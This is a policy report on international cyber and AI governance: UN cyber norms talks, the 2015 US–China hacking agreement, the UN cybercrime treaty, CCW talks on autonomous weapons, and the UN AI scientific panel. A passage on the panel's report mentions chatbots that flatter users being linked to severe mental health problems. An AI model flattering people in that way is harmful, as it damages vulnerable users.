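The next expert group failed to agree on how international law applies to cyber operations. According to ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, the talks collapsed over paragraph 34 of the draft, which covered self-defence, the laws of war and countermeasures. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's wrongful act. *Back to Square One*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, says that Russia, China and Cuba objected.

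Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) called the rejection irresponsible, arguing that no international lawyer could deny that these rules apply. According to The Cipher Brief, Russia and China objected because they feared the United States would use the wording to justify retaliation. Chinese officials also said privately that they were reluctant to commit to a legal position while their cyber capabilities were behind America's. Their reluctance resembles the Soviet reaction to the Baruch Plan, since a rule agreed early may favour whoever is ahead.

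The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* describes two accounts of the collapse. In one, the experts had agreed on about 95 percent of the report and Cuba blocked the rest at the last minute. In the other, China, Russia and the United States saw conflict in cyberspace so differently that failure was inevitable. The group's German chair, Karsten Geier, gave some support to both when he briefed the General Assembly's disarmament committee (United Nations, *First Committee, 19th meeting*, 2017). He had spent weeks after the last session looking for a compromise, and most but not all of the experts would have accepted his terms. He described the remaining divisions as "real, deeply held and worrisome".

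The size of the group was probably not the main problem, although Geier wondered whether 25 experts were too many for an informal exchange and too few to represent the UN. A group of 15 had failed in 2005, while bodies open to all 193 UN members reached consensus in 2021 and 2025. They did so largely by repeating what states had already accepted and leaving the hardest legal questions open.

After the failure, Russia and the United States each persuaded the General Assembly to set up the body it preferred, and two groups worked on the same subject from 2019. Russia's was open to all UN members, and the American one was another expert group. Both produced reports in 2021. The experts, including those from Russia and China, now recognised that the laws of war apply to cyber operations in an armed conflict, but they still did not agree on how these laws apply.

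The second open-ended working group adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, welcomes the permanent body it proposed, the Global Mechanism, but observes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the effort to develop norms. The Global Mechanism takes all its decisions by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that Russia disputed how the chair had been nominated within minutes of the body's opening in March 2026.

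At the first full session that July, several delegations warned that AI finds software vulnerabilities automatically and lets less skilled attackers do more, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). But delegations also asked the mechanism not to duplicate UN work on AI elsewhere, and some governments objected to accrediting outside organisations that wanted to take part. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the first meetings of the mechanism's specialised groups for 7–11 December 2026. After 28 years the UN has a permanent forum, a contact directory and norms that nearly every government says it supports. These may reduce misunderstandings, but they do not limit what a state may build.

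### The threat that came before the deal

The agreement of September 2015 followed more than two years of American pressure. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the US security company FireEye, traces how that pressure built up. In February 2013 the company's investigators published evidence that a Chinese military unit had been stealing from businesses for years. China called the accusation unfounded. A few months later Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, which made it harder for Washington to complain about other countries' surveillance.

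In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, the first such charges against members of a foreign government. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and organisations that steal trade secrets through hacking. By late August, American newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies.

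Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September for a state visit, and sanctions just before it would have embarrassed him. He sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington for several days of talks. On 16 September Obama described the alleged thefts as "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The presidents announced their agreement on 25 September.

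### What Obama and Xi promised

Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" intended to give companies a competitive advantage. The promise appears in The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and, in nearly identical words, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The close match mattered because neither side could later say it had agreed to something else. The agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty.

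The Obama–Xi agreement did not cover spying for military or political purposes, which both countries intended to continue. Earlier in 2015, the United States discovered that hackers had taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a federal agency. American officials suspected China, but a theft of that kind would not have broken the agreement even if proven.

Breaches were also hard to prove because the ban depended on the thief's purpose. FireEye often saw hackers take material, such as navigation technology, that could help either an army or a company. An investigator can establish which files left a network without knowing who used them afterwards. The word "knowingly" left another gap, since a government can deny knowing what its contractors do. Obama acknowledged part of this problem in The White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of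 China* (2015), where he accepted Xi's point that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China.

The two sides made the same promise, but it required more of China. Obama said the United States did not hack for commercial gain, so by its own account it had nothing to change. China had to give up something that American officials believed it did on a large scale. Downs and colleagues, who warned that high compliance can reflect an easy promise, would count this as a fairly deep commitment for China and an empty one for the United States.

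Neither text provided for inspections or penalties. Inspectors were less necessary than in arms control, because the victims could check their own networks for intrusions without entering China. The American threat of sanctions served as the penalty, and Obama kept it in place. He told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?", and said he would use sanctions and other tools against hackers if necessary.

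The presidents also created a ministerial dialogue to meet twice a year and review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with investigations. They added a hotline for problems that officials could not settle, similar to the incident channel the two countries agreed on for AI in September 2026. The dialogue met in December 2015 and twice in 2016. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that China sent senior officials to the June 2016 meeting even though the US homeland security secretary had withdrawn after a mass shooting in Orlando. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a new one, which met once, in October 2017.

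In the agreement, both presidents also welcomed the UN experts' report of that summer and promised to promote its norms. They added a rule against commercial theft, which the UN group had left out. This rule then spread beyond the two countries. China made similar promises to Britain, Australia and Canada, and the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, adopted the rule in November 2015, within two months of the agreement.

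### What FireEye counted

The best-known evidence on whether China complied comes from FireEye, which studied 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, it found 262 compromises, which it defined as cases where one of these groups got into a victim's network remotely. Of these, 182 were at American organisations and the rest were in 25 other places.

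FireEye recorded more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the decline at 90 percent over two years. But the decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. It concluded that the agreement was only "one point amongst dramatic changes".

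Some hacking continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their targets included an American aerospace company and several chip-related manufacturers. In many of these cases FireEye saw hackers collecting passwords or leaving themselves a way back in, but not taking data.

These figures have three weaknesses as a test of the agreement. FireEye could see only its customers' networks, those of victims who asked it to investigate, and data from its own products, though it considered this picture reasonably representative. It attributed attacks using clues such as working hours and language settings, which a careful group can fake. It also counted intrusions for every purpose, including the political and military spying that the agreement allowed, so a fall in the total doesn't prove that commercial theft fell by the same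 amount. In June 2016, a senior Obama administration official said the government was not yet ready to declare that China was fully complying.

### Why the intrusions fell

American pressure fits the timing best. The decline started within weeks of the charges against the five officers, and the later drop came when the threat of sanctions was most credible. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, named that threat among the causes. On this explanation, the decline began before the deal because China was already responding to the pressure that later produced it, so the early start does not show that diplomacy failed.

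Chinese domestic politics may also explain the decline. Xi was tightening control over the armed forces and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain, which probably included hacking to order for companies. This anti-corruption campaign began in 2012 and could have contributed. Xi also moved much of the military's cyber work into a new Strategic Support Force, but he did so on 31 December 2015, after the decline had begun.

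Hackers may also have become better at hiding. After a report exposed its favourite tools in late 2014, one group replaced many of them, in some cases with versions designed to avoid detection. Another group did not change its tools for two years. FireEye found no coordinated shift across the groups, so concealment is unlikely to explain most of a 90 percent fall.

But FireEye's count could easily have missed a campaign described in an American indictment of December 2018. According to the indictment, from about 2014 hackers working with China's Ministry of State Security broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and used those connections to reach the clients. Such an attack can look like ordinary maintenance. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have been work moving from military units to a civilian agency whose intrusions were harder to detect.

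The agreement itself probably had a modest effect, since the reduction that FireEye measured was already under way. It let Xi satisfy an American demand without admitting guilt, and it gave officials in both countries a standard and a regular meeting for raising complaints.

### The theft resumed

The decline in theft, whatever its cause, did not last. In July 2018 the US counterintelligence centre still reported less Chinese hacking than before the agreement. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that attacks had fallen dramatically after 2015 but that China was now "well beyond the bounds" of what it had promised. In the same month the US trade representative reported that Chinese hacking for commercial purposes had continued and become more frequent and sophisticated. The December indictment accused two men of stealing from more than 45 technology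 companies, and Britain, Australia, Japan and others joined in criticising China, which denied all the accusations.

The United States is a party to the dispute, and in 2018 the Trump administration was using American findings to justify tariffs. The indictment contains specific accusations about companies and methods, but no court has tested them because the accused men are in China.

The resumption of commercial hacking is consistent with the view that the threat of sanctions influenced Beijing more than its promise did. In 2015 Beijing could avoid sanctions by reducing commercial hacking. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs over a long list of trade complaints, and giving up commercial hacking alone would hardly have removed them. The agreement was also designed to work through regular contact between officials, which had mostly ended a year earlier. Neither government has formally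 renounced the agreement.

The 2015 agreement seems to have helped restrain China for two or three years at most. This is a short time compared with the nuclear agreements, but the UN norms have no comparable record of a measured fall in any activity they cover. Nobody had threatened sanctions to get China or Russia to accept the UN norms.

### A binding treaty on cybercrime

The UN eventually produced a binding treaty on cybercrime, again on Russia's initiative. Russia had refused to join the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe finished in 2001 and that the United States supports. One reason was that the convention allows investigators to obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start drafting a worldwide treaty. The United States and EU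 member states voted against.

They then took part in the negotiations and changed the result. Russia had wanted a long list of offences, including online extremism, but the final list is much shorter and covers acts such as breaking into computers, online fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material. The negotiators could adopt substantive decisions by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so no single country could block the treaty. They agreed on the text without a vote in August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime that December.

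About 70 states signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia, Britain and many members of the European Union. The United States did not sign, saying it was still reviewing the text. The convention is open for signature until 31 December 2026 and takes effect 90 days after 40 states have ratified it. At the start of 2026 it was far short of that number.

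The convention requires its parties to make these acts crimes and to help one another investigate them, but it does little about governments' own hacking. This is because its main offences cover access to a computer "without right", and a state will regard its own intelligence officers as having that right. Verdier's theory would predict this outcome, since great powers accept common rules more easily when those rules target others.

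Human rights groups, technology companies and security researchers opposed the treaty, mainly because it requires parties to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, even one committed without a computer. The treaty defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes criticising the ruler or having a same-sex relationship. Critics also fear that governments will keep surveillance requests secret, and that researchers could be prosecuted under the hacking offences for testing systems in good faith.

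Defenders of the convention point to its safeguards, including a clause under which nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. Iran tried to delete the clause, but negotiators rejected the proposal by 102 votes to 23. A government can also reject a request if it believes the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnicity. The Biden administration argued that democracies would have more influence over how states applied the treaty if they joined it.

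These safeguards should protect a dissident whose data is in a country with independent courts and officials willing to refuse requests, but they do much less when the government holding the data also jails its critics. Such governments could already exchange evidence, but the convention gives them a standard procedure and a UN treaty to cite.

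## Autonomous weapons: twelve years of UN talks

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed them at the UN since 2014, but they must decide by consensus, unlike the negotiators of the cybercrime convention, who could vote if they failed to reach it. So far they have agreed on principles and draft texts but no treaty.

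The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia. Most of its rules are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth. The parties adopted the most recent protocol in 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, a Geneva group that favours a treaty.

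### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human crew would react too slowly. The Israeli Harpy drone, which China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects. Newer systems can use cameras to recognise a vehicle or a person and keep attacking after jamming cuts the link to their operator.

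A 2012 Pentagon directive defined autonomous weapons broadly as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban these weapons. China's 2018 and 2022 papers for the talks focus on a much smaller class, which the later paper calls "unacceptable". A weapon in this class is lethal, operates without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of the target, and teaches itself to do things people did not expect.

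| System | Autonomous under the Pentagon's definition? | "Unacceptable" under China's? |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles automatically | Yes | No, the crew can switch it off |
| Drone that hunts for radars | Yes | No, it attacks only one kind of target |
| Drone that finds and kills soldiers, but which an operator can recall | Yes | No, the operator can stop it |
| Weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately, while learning new behaviour | Yes | Yes |
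| Software that recommends targets for a person to approve | No | No |

No army has much use for a weapon that it cannot stop and that may kill its own soldiers, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A treaty built on China's definition would therefore be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it would require almost nothing of anyone. But a ban on everything in the Pentagon's definition would outlaw air defences that many navies rely on. Most supporters of a treaty want to define the weapons broadly, ban some of them and regulate the rest. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues for a specific ban on systems that target people.

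All these proposals leave out software that only recommends targets, although such software may matter more in current wars. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises media reports, cited by the Guardian, that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving them all would have less than four seconds for each.

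### From guiding principles to a rolling text

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the CCW's parties then set up a formal expert group open to all parties. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which confirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons for legality. No army had to change anything to comply, which helps explain why every party could accept the principles.

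At the 2021 review conference, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the United States, Russia and India were among those that opposed it. The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). A few months later, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia held up the group's agenda, and delegates had to hold much of their session informally.

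The rival proposals came from very different groups of countries. In 2022 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea submitted a paper on principles and good practices, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In 2023 fourteen countries, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria but no major military power, submitted a draft sixth protocol, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

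In November 2023 the parties agreed on wording that both sides could accept. The group would write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this "a carefully crafted formula", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. He kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented. The draft took the two-part approach of banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and requiring human judgement and control over others.

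The CCW's parties found it no easier to agree on procedure. Their 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and delegates skipped the general debate.

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. It contains a definition and affirms the need for human control, but campaigners complained that it does not deal with weapons designed to strike people, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. The consensus rule also let opponents remove provisions that most states supported. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on. The final version no longer covers design and development, so it mainly covers how armies use the weapons. It also omits ethics, predictability,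 reliability, explainability and traceability, some of which engineers could have tested before a weapon entered service. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the draft.

### Five days in Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide whether to begin those negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees suggested 30 days spread over two years.

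Before the conference, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia was expected to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda, and the conference had to cancel some of its formal meetings.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate then lost its force a few words at a time. By Thursday evening delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the chairs offered a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" overnight, and at about two in the morning they were seeking only a mandate to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions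 and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three.

Under the final decision, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). This is some progress on paper, since the group's task has grown from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to a whole instrument. But any party can block the text during drafting, and again when the parties decide on its legal status.

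Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the United States was looking for a text everyone could accept. Løvold blames both countries, but it is hard to say how much each mattered because, under the consensus rule, once Russia had objected, no other state that disliked the mandate needed to. The United States had also wanted a weaker text and had suggested taking five years to work out a mandate. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* quotes Lex International as saying that India and Israel were key opponents too.

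The result falls well short of what Secretary-General António Guterres requested. In July 2023 he called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, but states missed that easier target too. Even if the group finishes on time and the parties choose a protocol, governments will still have to ratify it after 2028. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement in a divided world. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate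 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

### How the General Assembly voted

The General Assembly does not require consensus, so a minority of states can be outvoted. It first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023. The figures below come from its First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament resolutions before they reach the full Assembly.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China | Russia |
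|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | For | Against |
| 2025 | Completion of the draft elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Did not vote against | Against |

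The full General Assembly adopted the first three resolutions by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6. The other three opponents in committee in 2026 were Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

These majorities are larger than the support for a treaty. The Biden administration opposed any new binding rules but voted for the first two resolutions because those resolutions only asked for a report and more discussion. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. During the Review Conference, the coalition counted 98 countries that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one, though the conference had fewer members than the Assembly.

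The 2024 resolution widened the discussion. According to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, the Assembly held its first meeting devoted to autonomous weapons in May 2025, and the meeting also covered ethics, human rights and use by armed groups, which the CCW doesn't address. More than 60 UN members are not parties to the CCW and have no vote there. At the Review Conference, an Egyptian delegate shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-members.

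### What the three powers want

The United States argues that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that voluntary guidelines are enough. It has held this position under presidents of both parties, although the Trump administration votes against resolutions that its predecessor supported.

Russia agrees that existing law is enough. In a 2024 paper it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests and should stay within the consensus framework. Consensus suits Russia because it lets Russia block any text, whereas in the General Assembly Russia loses by more than 150 votes. Russia is also fighting a war in which jamming gives both sides a strong reason to make drones more autonomous.

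China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. According to the Guardian report, it was open to a new protocol at the Review Conference. It also let through the September text, whose definition seems broader than its own. This may mean that China is moving towards the majority. But Beijing could safely take the same position if it expected Russia and the United States to block a protocol anyway. Its narrow definition would also let it sign a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want. Offering China a treaty that covers drones an operator can recall would test its intentions, but negotiations have not yet got far enough for anyone to do that.

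Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed human control over autonomous weapons directly, in the same week as the Geneva conference.

### Declarations and summits outside the UN

States that wanted faster results had already tried writing non-binding texts outside the UN. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. At the summit, the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

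The American declaration covers all military AI, including logistics and intelligence. Its endorsers promise to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly, train the people who operate them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also included a promise of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 version left this out.

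| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| US-led political declaration, revised November 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 at the summit | Yes | No | No |
| Pathways to action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 at the summit | No | No | No |

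The latest text, from the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, has twenty principles on matters such as human responsibility and clear chains of command. Canada, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it. The United States and China did not, even though the text was not binding and the organisers needed no one's consent to publish it. The consensus rule can therefore explain only part of the UN's difficulty. Both powers now seem reluctant to accept even voluntary principles that other countries have written.

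The American declaration probably influences armies that work closely with the United States more than its legal status suggests, because it gives them a common checklist for testing and training. It included no way to check what members do. Most of its content matched Pentagon policy at the time, so the United States had to change little to follow it. It did not commit China or Russia to anything.

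### Whether the willing should leave

After the Review Conference, some observers and former military officials said states should consider a process outside the CCW. Such a process has two precedents. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on landmines but would not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty elsewhere. They finished a ban on anti-personnel mines within a year. In 2007 Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and negotiators adopted a ban after fifteen months. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

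Both bans worked well for a long time among the states that joined. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks by the end of 2023. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013.

The treaties also seem to have influenced one of the powers that stayed out. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, and in 2014 it limited their use to the Korean peninsula. Its last manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, after orders fell and investors put pressure on it. This is the kind of evidence that would support Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, although the United States had also fought few wars in which it badly wanted these weapons.

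The war in Ukraine then tested these norms. Russia has used both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions extensively there. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty, which Russia never joined, because they fear a Russian attack. Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty.

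Such a treaty would probably be harder to uphold for autonomous weapons than for landmines. Armies could give up landmines because they had other ways to hold ground, but they expect autonomy to become more useful as AI improves. Breaches would also be harder to prove. An investigator can identify a landmine from its fragments, whereas a piloted drone and one that picks its own targets may differ only in software.

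Those who want to stay in the CCW can cite its ban on blinding lasers. In 1995 the parties agreed on a protocol against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. The Pentagon cancelled one of its laser programmes around that time. China, which had displayed such a weapon at an arms fair, joined the protocol in 1998, and Russia and the United States joined later. This is a rare case of great powers accepting a limit in advance under the consensus rule. But the ban is narrow, and they had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier.

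Negotiating outside the CCW would almost certainly produce a stronger text, which could discourage companies and smaller armies from building weapons that target people. It probably would not restrain the United States, China or Russia in the next few years, but the CCW is not restraining them either. States could also use the two years of talks in Geneva to prepare a treaty, then finish it elsewhere if Russia or the United States blocked it in 2028. The General Assembly could start negotiations outside the CCW by vote, as it did for the nuclear ban, but some of the 163 governments that supported negotiations within the CCW might not vote to bypass it.

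A new treaty would also need support from countries that make advanced weapons. Britain, France and Germany all ratified the landmine ban before it took effect in 1999, but in Geneva, according to the Guardian report, they resisted a binding text and preferred a voluntary one.

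## The UN's AI resolutions, scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN's work on civilian AI has moved much faster than its talks on autonomous weapons. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions and a digital compact, and created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. None of these steps limits what a state or company may build, which is partly why governments could agree so quickly. The steps also exclude military AI.

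### Two resolutions that cost nothing

The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote on 21 March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors. It encourages governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to help poorer countries use it for development. Its strongest passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot be used in line with international human rights law. The Assembly did not say which systems it meant or ask anyone to identify them. States already had a duty to respect human rights, whatever tools they used.

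China's resolution passed on 1 July 2024, also without a vote. It concerns capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, an indirect criticism of American export controls on advanced chips. The United States backed it anyway, as China had backed the American text. Both resolutions were recommendations, so neither government had to spend money or accept a limit.

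### What the advisory body proposed

Secretary-General António Guterres had meanwhile sought more ambitious ideas from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts he convened in October 2023. It included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as two Chinese academics. In an interim report that December, the group wrote that it could not rule out a need for binding global rules with enforcement. *Governing AI for Humanity*, its final report of September 2024, did not recommend such rules. The group had considered an international AI agency that could monitor and verify states' activities, but it only advised governments to think about one if the risks became more serious.

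The group's best argument for a UN role was that 118 countries had joined none of the seven non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined, while seven countries had joined all of them. One of these initiatives was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at a British summit in 2023.

The final report made seven proposals.

| Proposal, September 2024 | What governments did with it |
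|---|---|
| Scientific panel on AI | Created it in August 2025 |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Created it, but with one meeting a year |
| Exchange for AI standards | Left it to existing standards organisations |
| Network for capacity-building | Left it to voluntary partnerships |
| Global fund for AI | Asked for financing options; no fund by September 2026 |
| Global framework for AI data | Set up a working group on data governance in general |
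| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Set up an office for digital technology as a whole |

Governments created a scientific panel to write reports and a Global Dialogue to hold meetings. They reduced, delegated or postponed the other proposals, including the fund that many developing countries wanted most.

### What the compact and Resolution 79/325 require

The Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote in September 2024, days after the advisory body reported. The compact is a political commitment in which governments promised to set up the panel and the dialogue. They spent most of the following year negotiating the terms, which they settled in Resolution 79/325 of August 2025.

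That resolution creates duties only for the UN. The Secretary-General has to find candidates for the panel, the panel has to report every year, and the UN has to organise the dialogue. No state has to attend the dialogue, give the panel information or act on its findings. The dialogue's stated purpose is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and help AI contribute to development, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

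### Forty scientists and 117 votes

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. Under the resolution, members serve in a personal capacity for three years, no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Guterres proposed forty names from all five UN regions, and in February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour.

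The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States had no veto in the General Assembly, so the panel went ahead. Its members included American and Chinese scientists.

### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they regulate but may find it is too late to act once the evidence is clear.

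The rapid progress of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, shows how serious this dilemma could be. Tanner and colleagues report the panel's figure that the length of software task these agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.7 to 5.7 times in the ten months between the first and second meetings of the UN's dialogue. The panel found that reliable methods of controlling such agents lag behind.

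The report also covers existing harms, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health problems. It identifies more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, most of them voluntary and run by companies, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The panel argues that countries are unequal in their ability to influence how AI develops, as well as in their ability to use it. Its figures, which place three-quarters of computing power in the United States, support this.

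Because the panel chose not to recommend policies, governments that disagree about regulation can still use the same evidence. Endorsing a treaty would also have given Washington another reason to dismiss the panel's science. But the choice left the delegates who met in Geneva a few days later with the panel's warning and no proposal to discuss. Speaking for himself in September, Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked the Security Council for a licensing system for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. A government that dislikes licensing may find it hard to separate the panel's findings from his opinions.

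### Who the panel should be independent of

Governments agreed that the panel should be independent but disagreed about what that meant. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives an account by Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations. His bloc wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

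The negotiators found it easier to agree that the panel needed protection from technology companies, which pay for much AI research. Yet four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. They bring some knowledge of how companies build frontier systems, much of which is not public, but their membership means that the panel needs strict rules on conflicts of interest. Resolution 79/325 did not say how the panel should adopt its procedures. Oweke attributes this omission to governments settling for a vague text because they could not agree on details.

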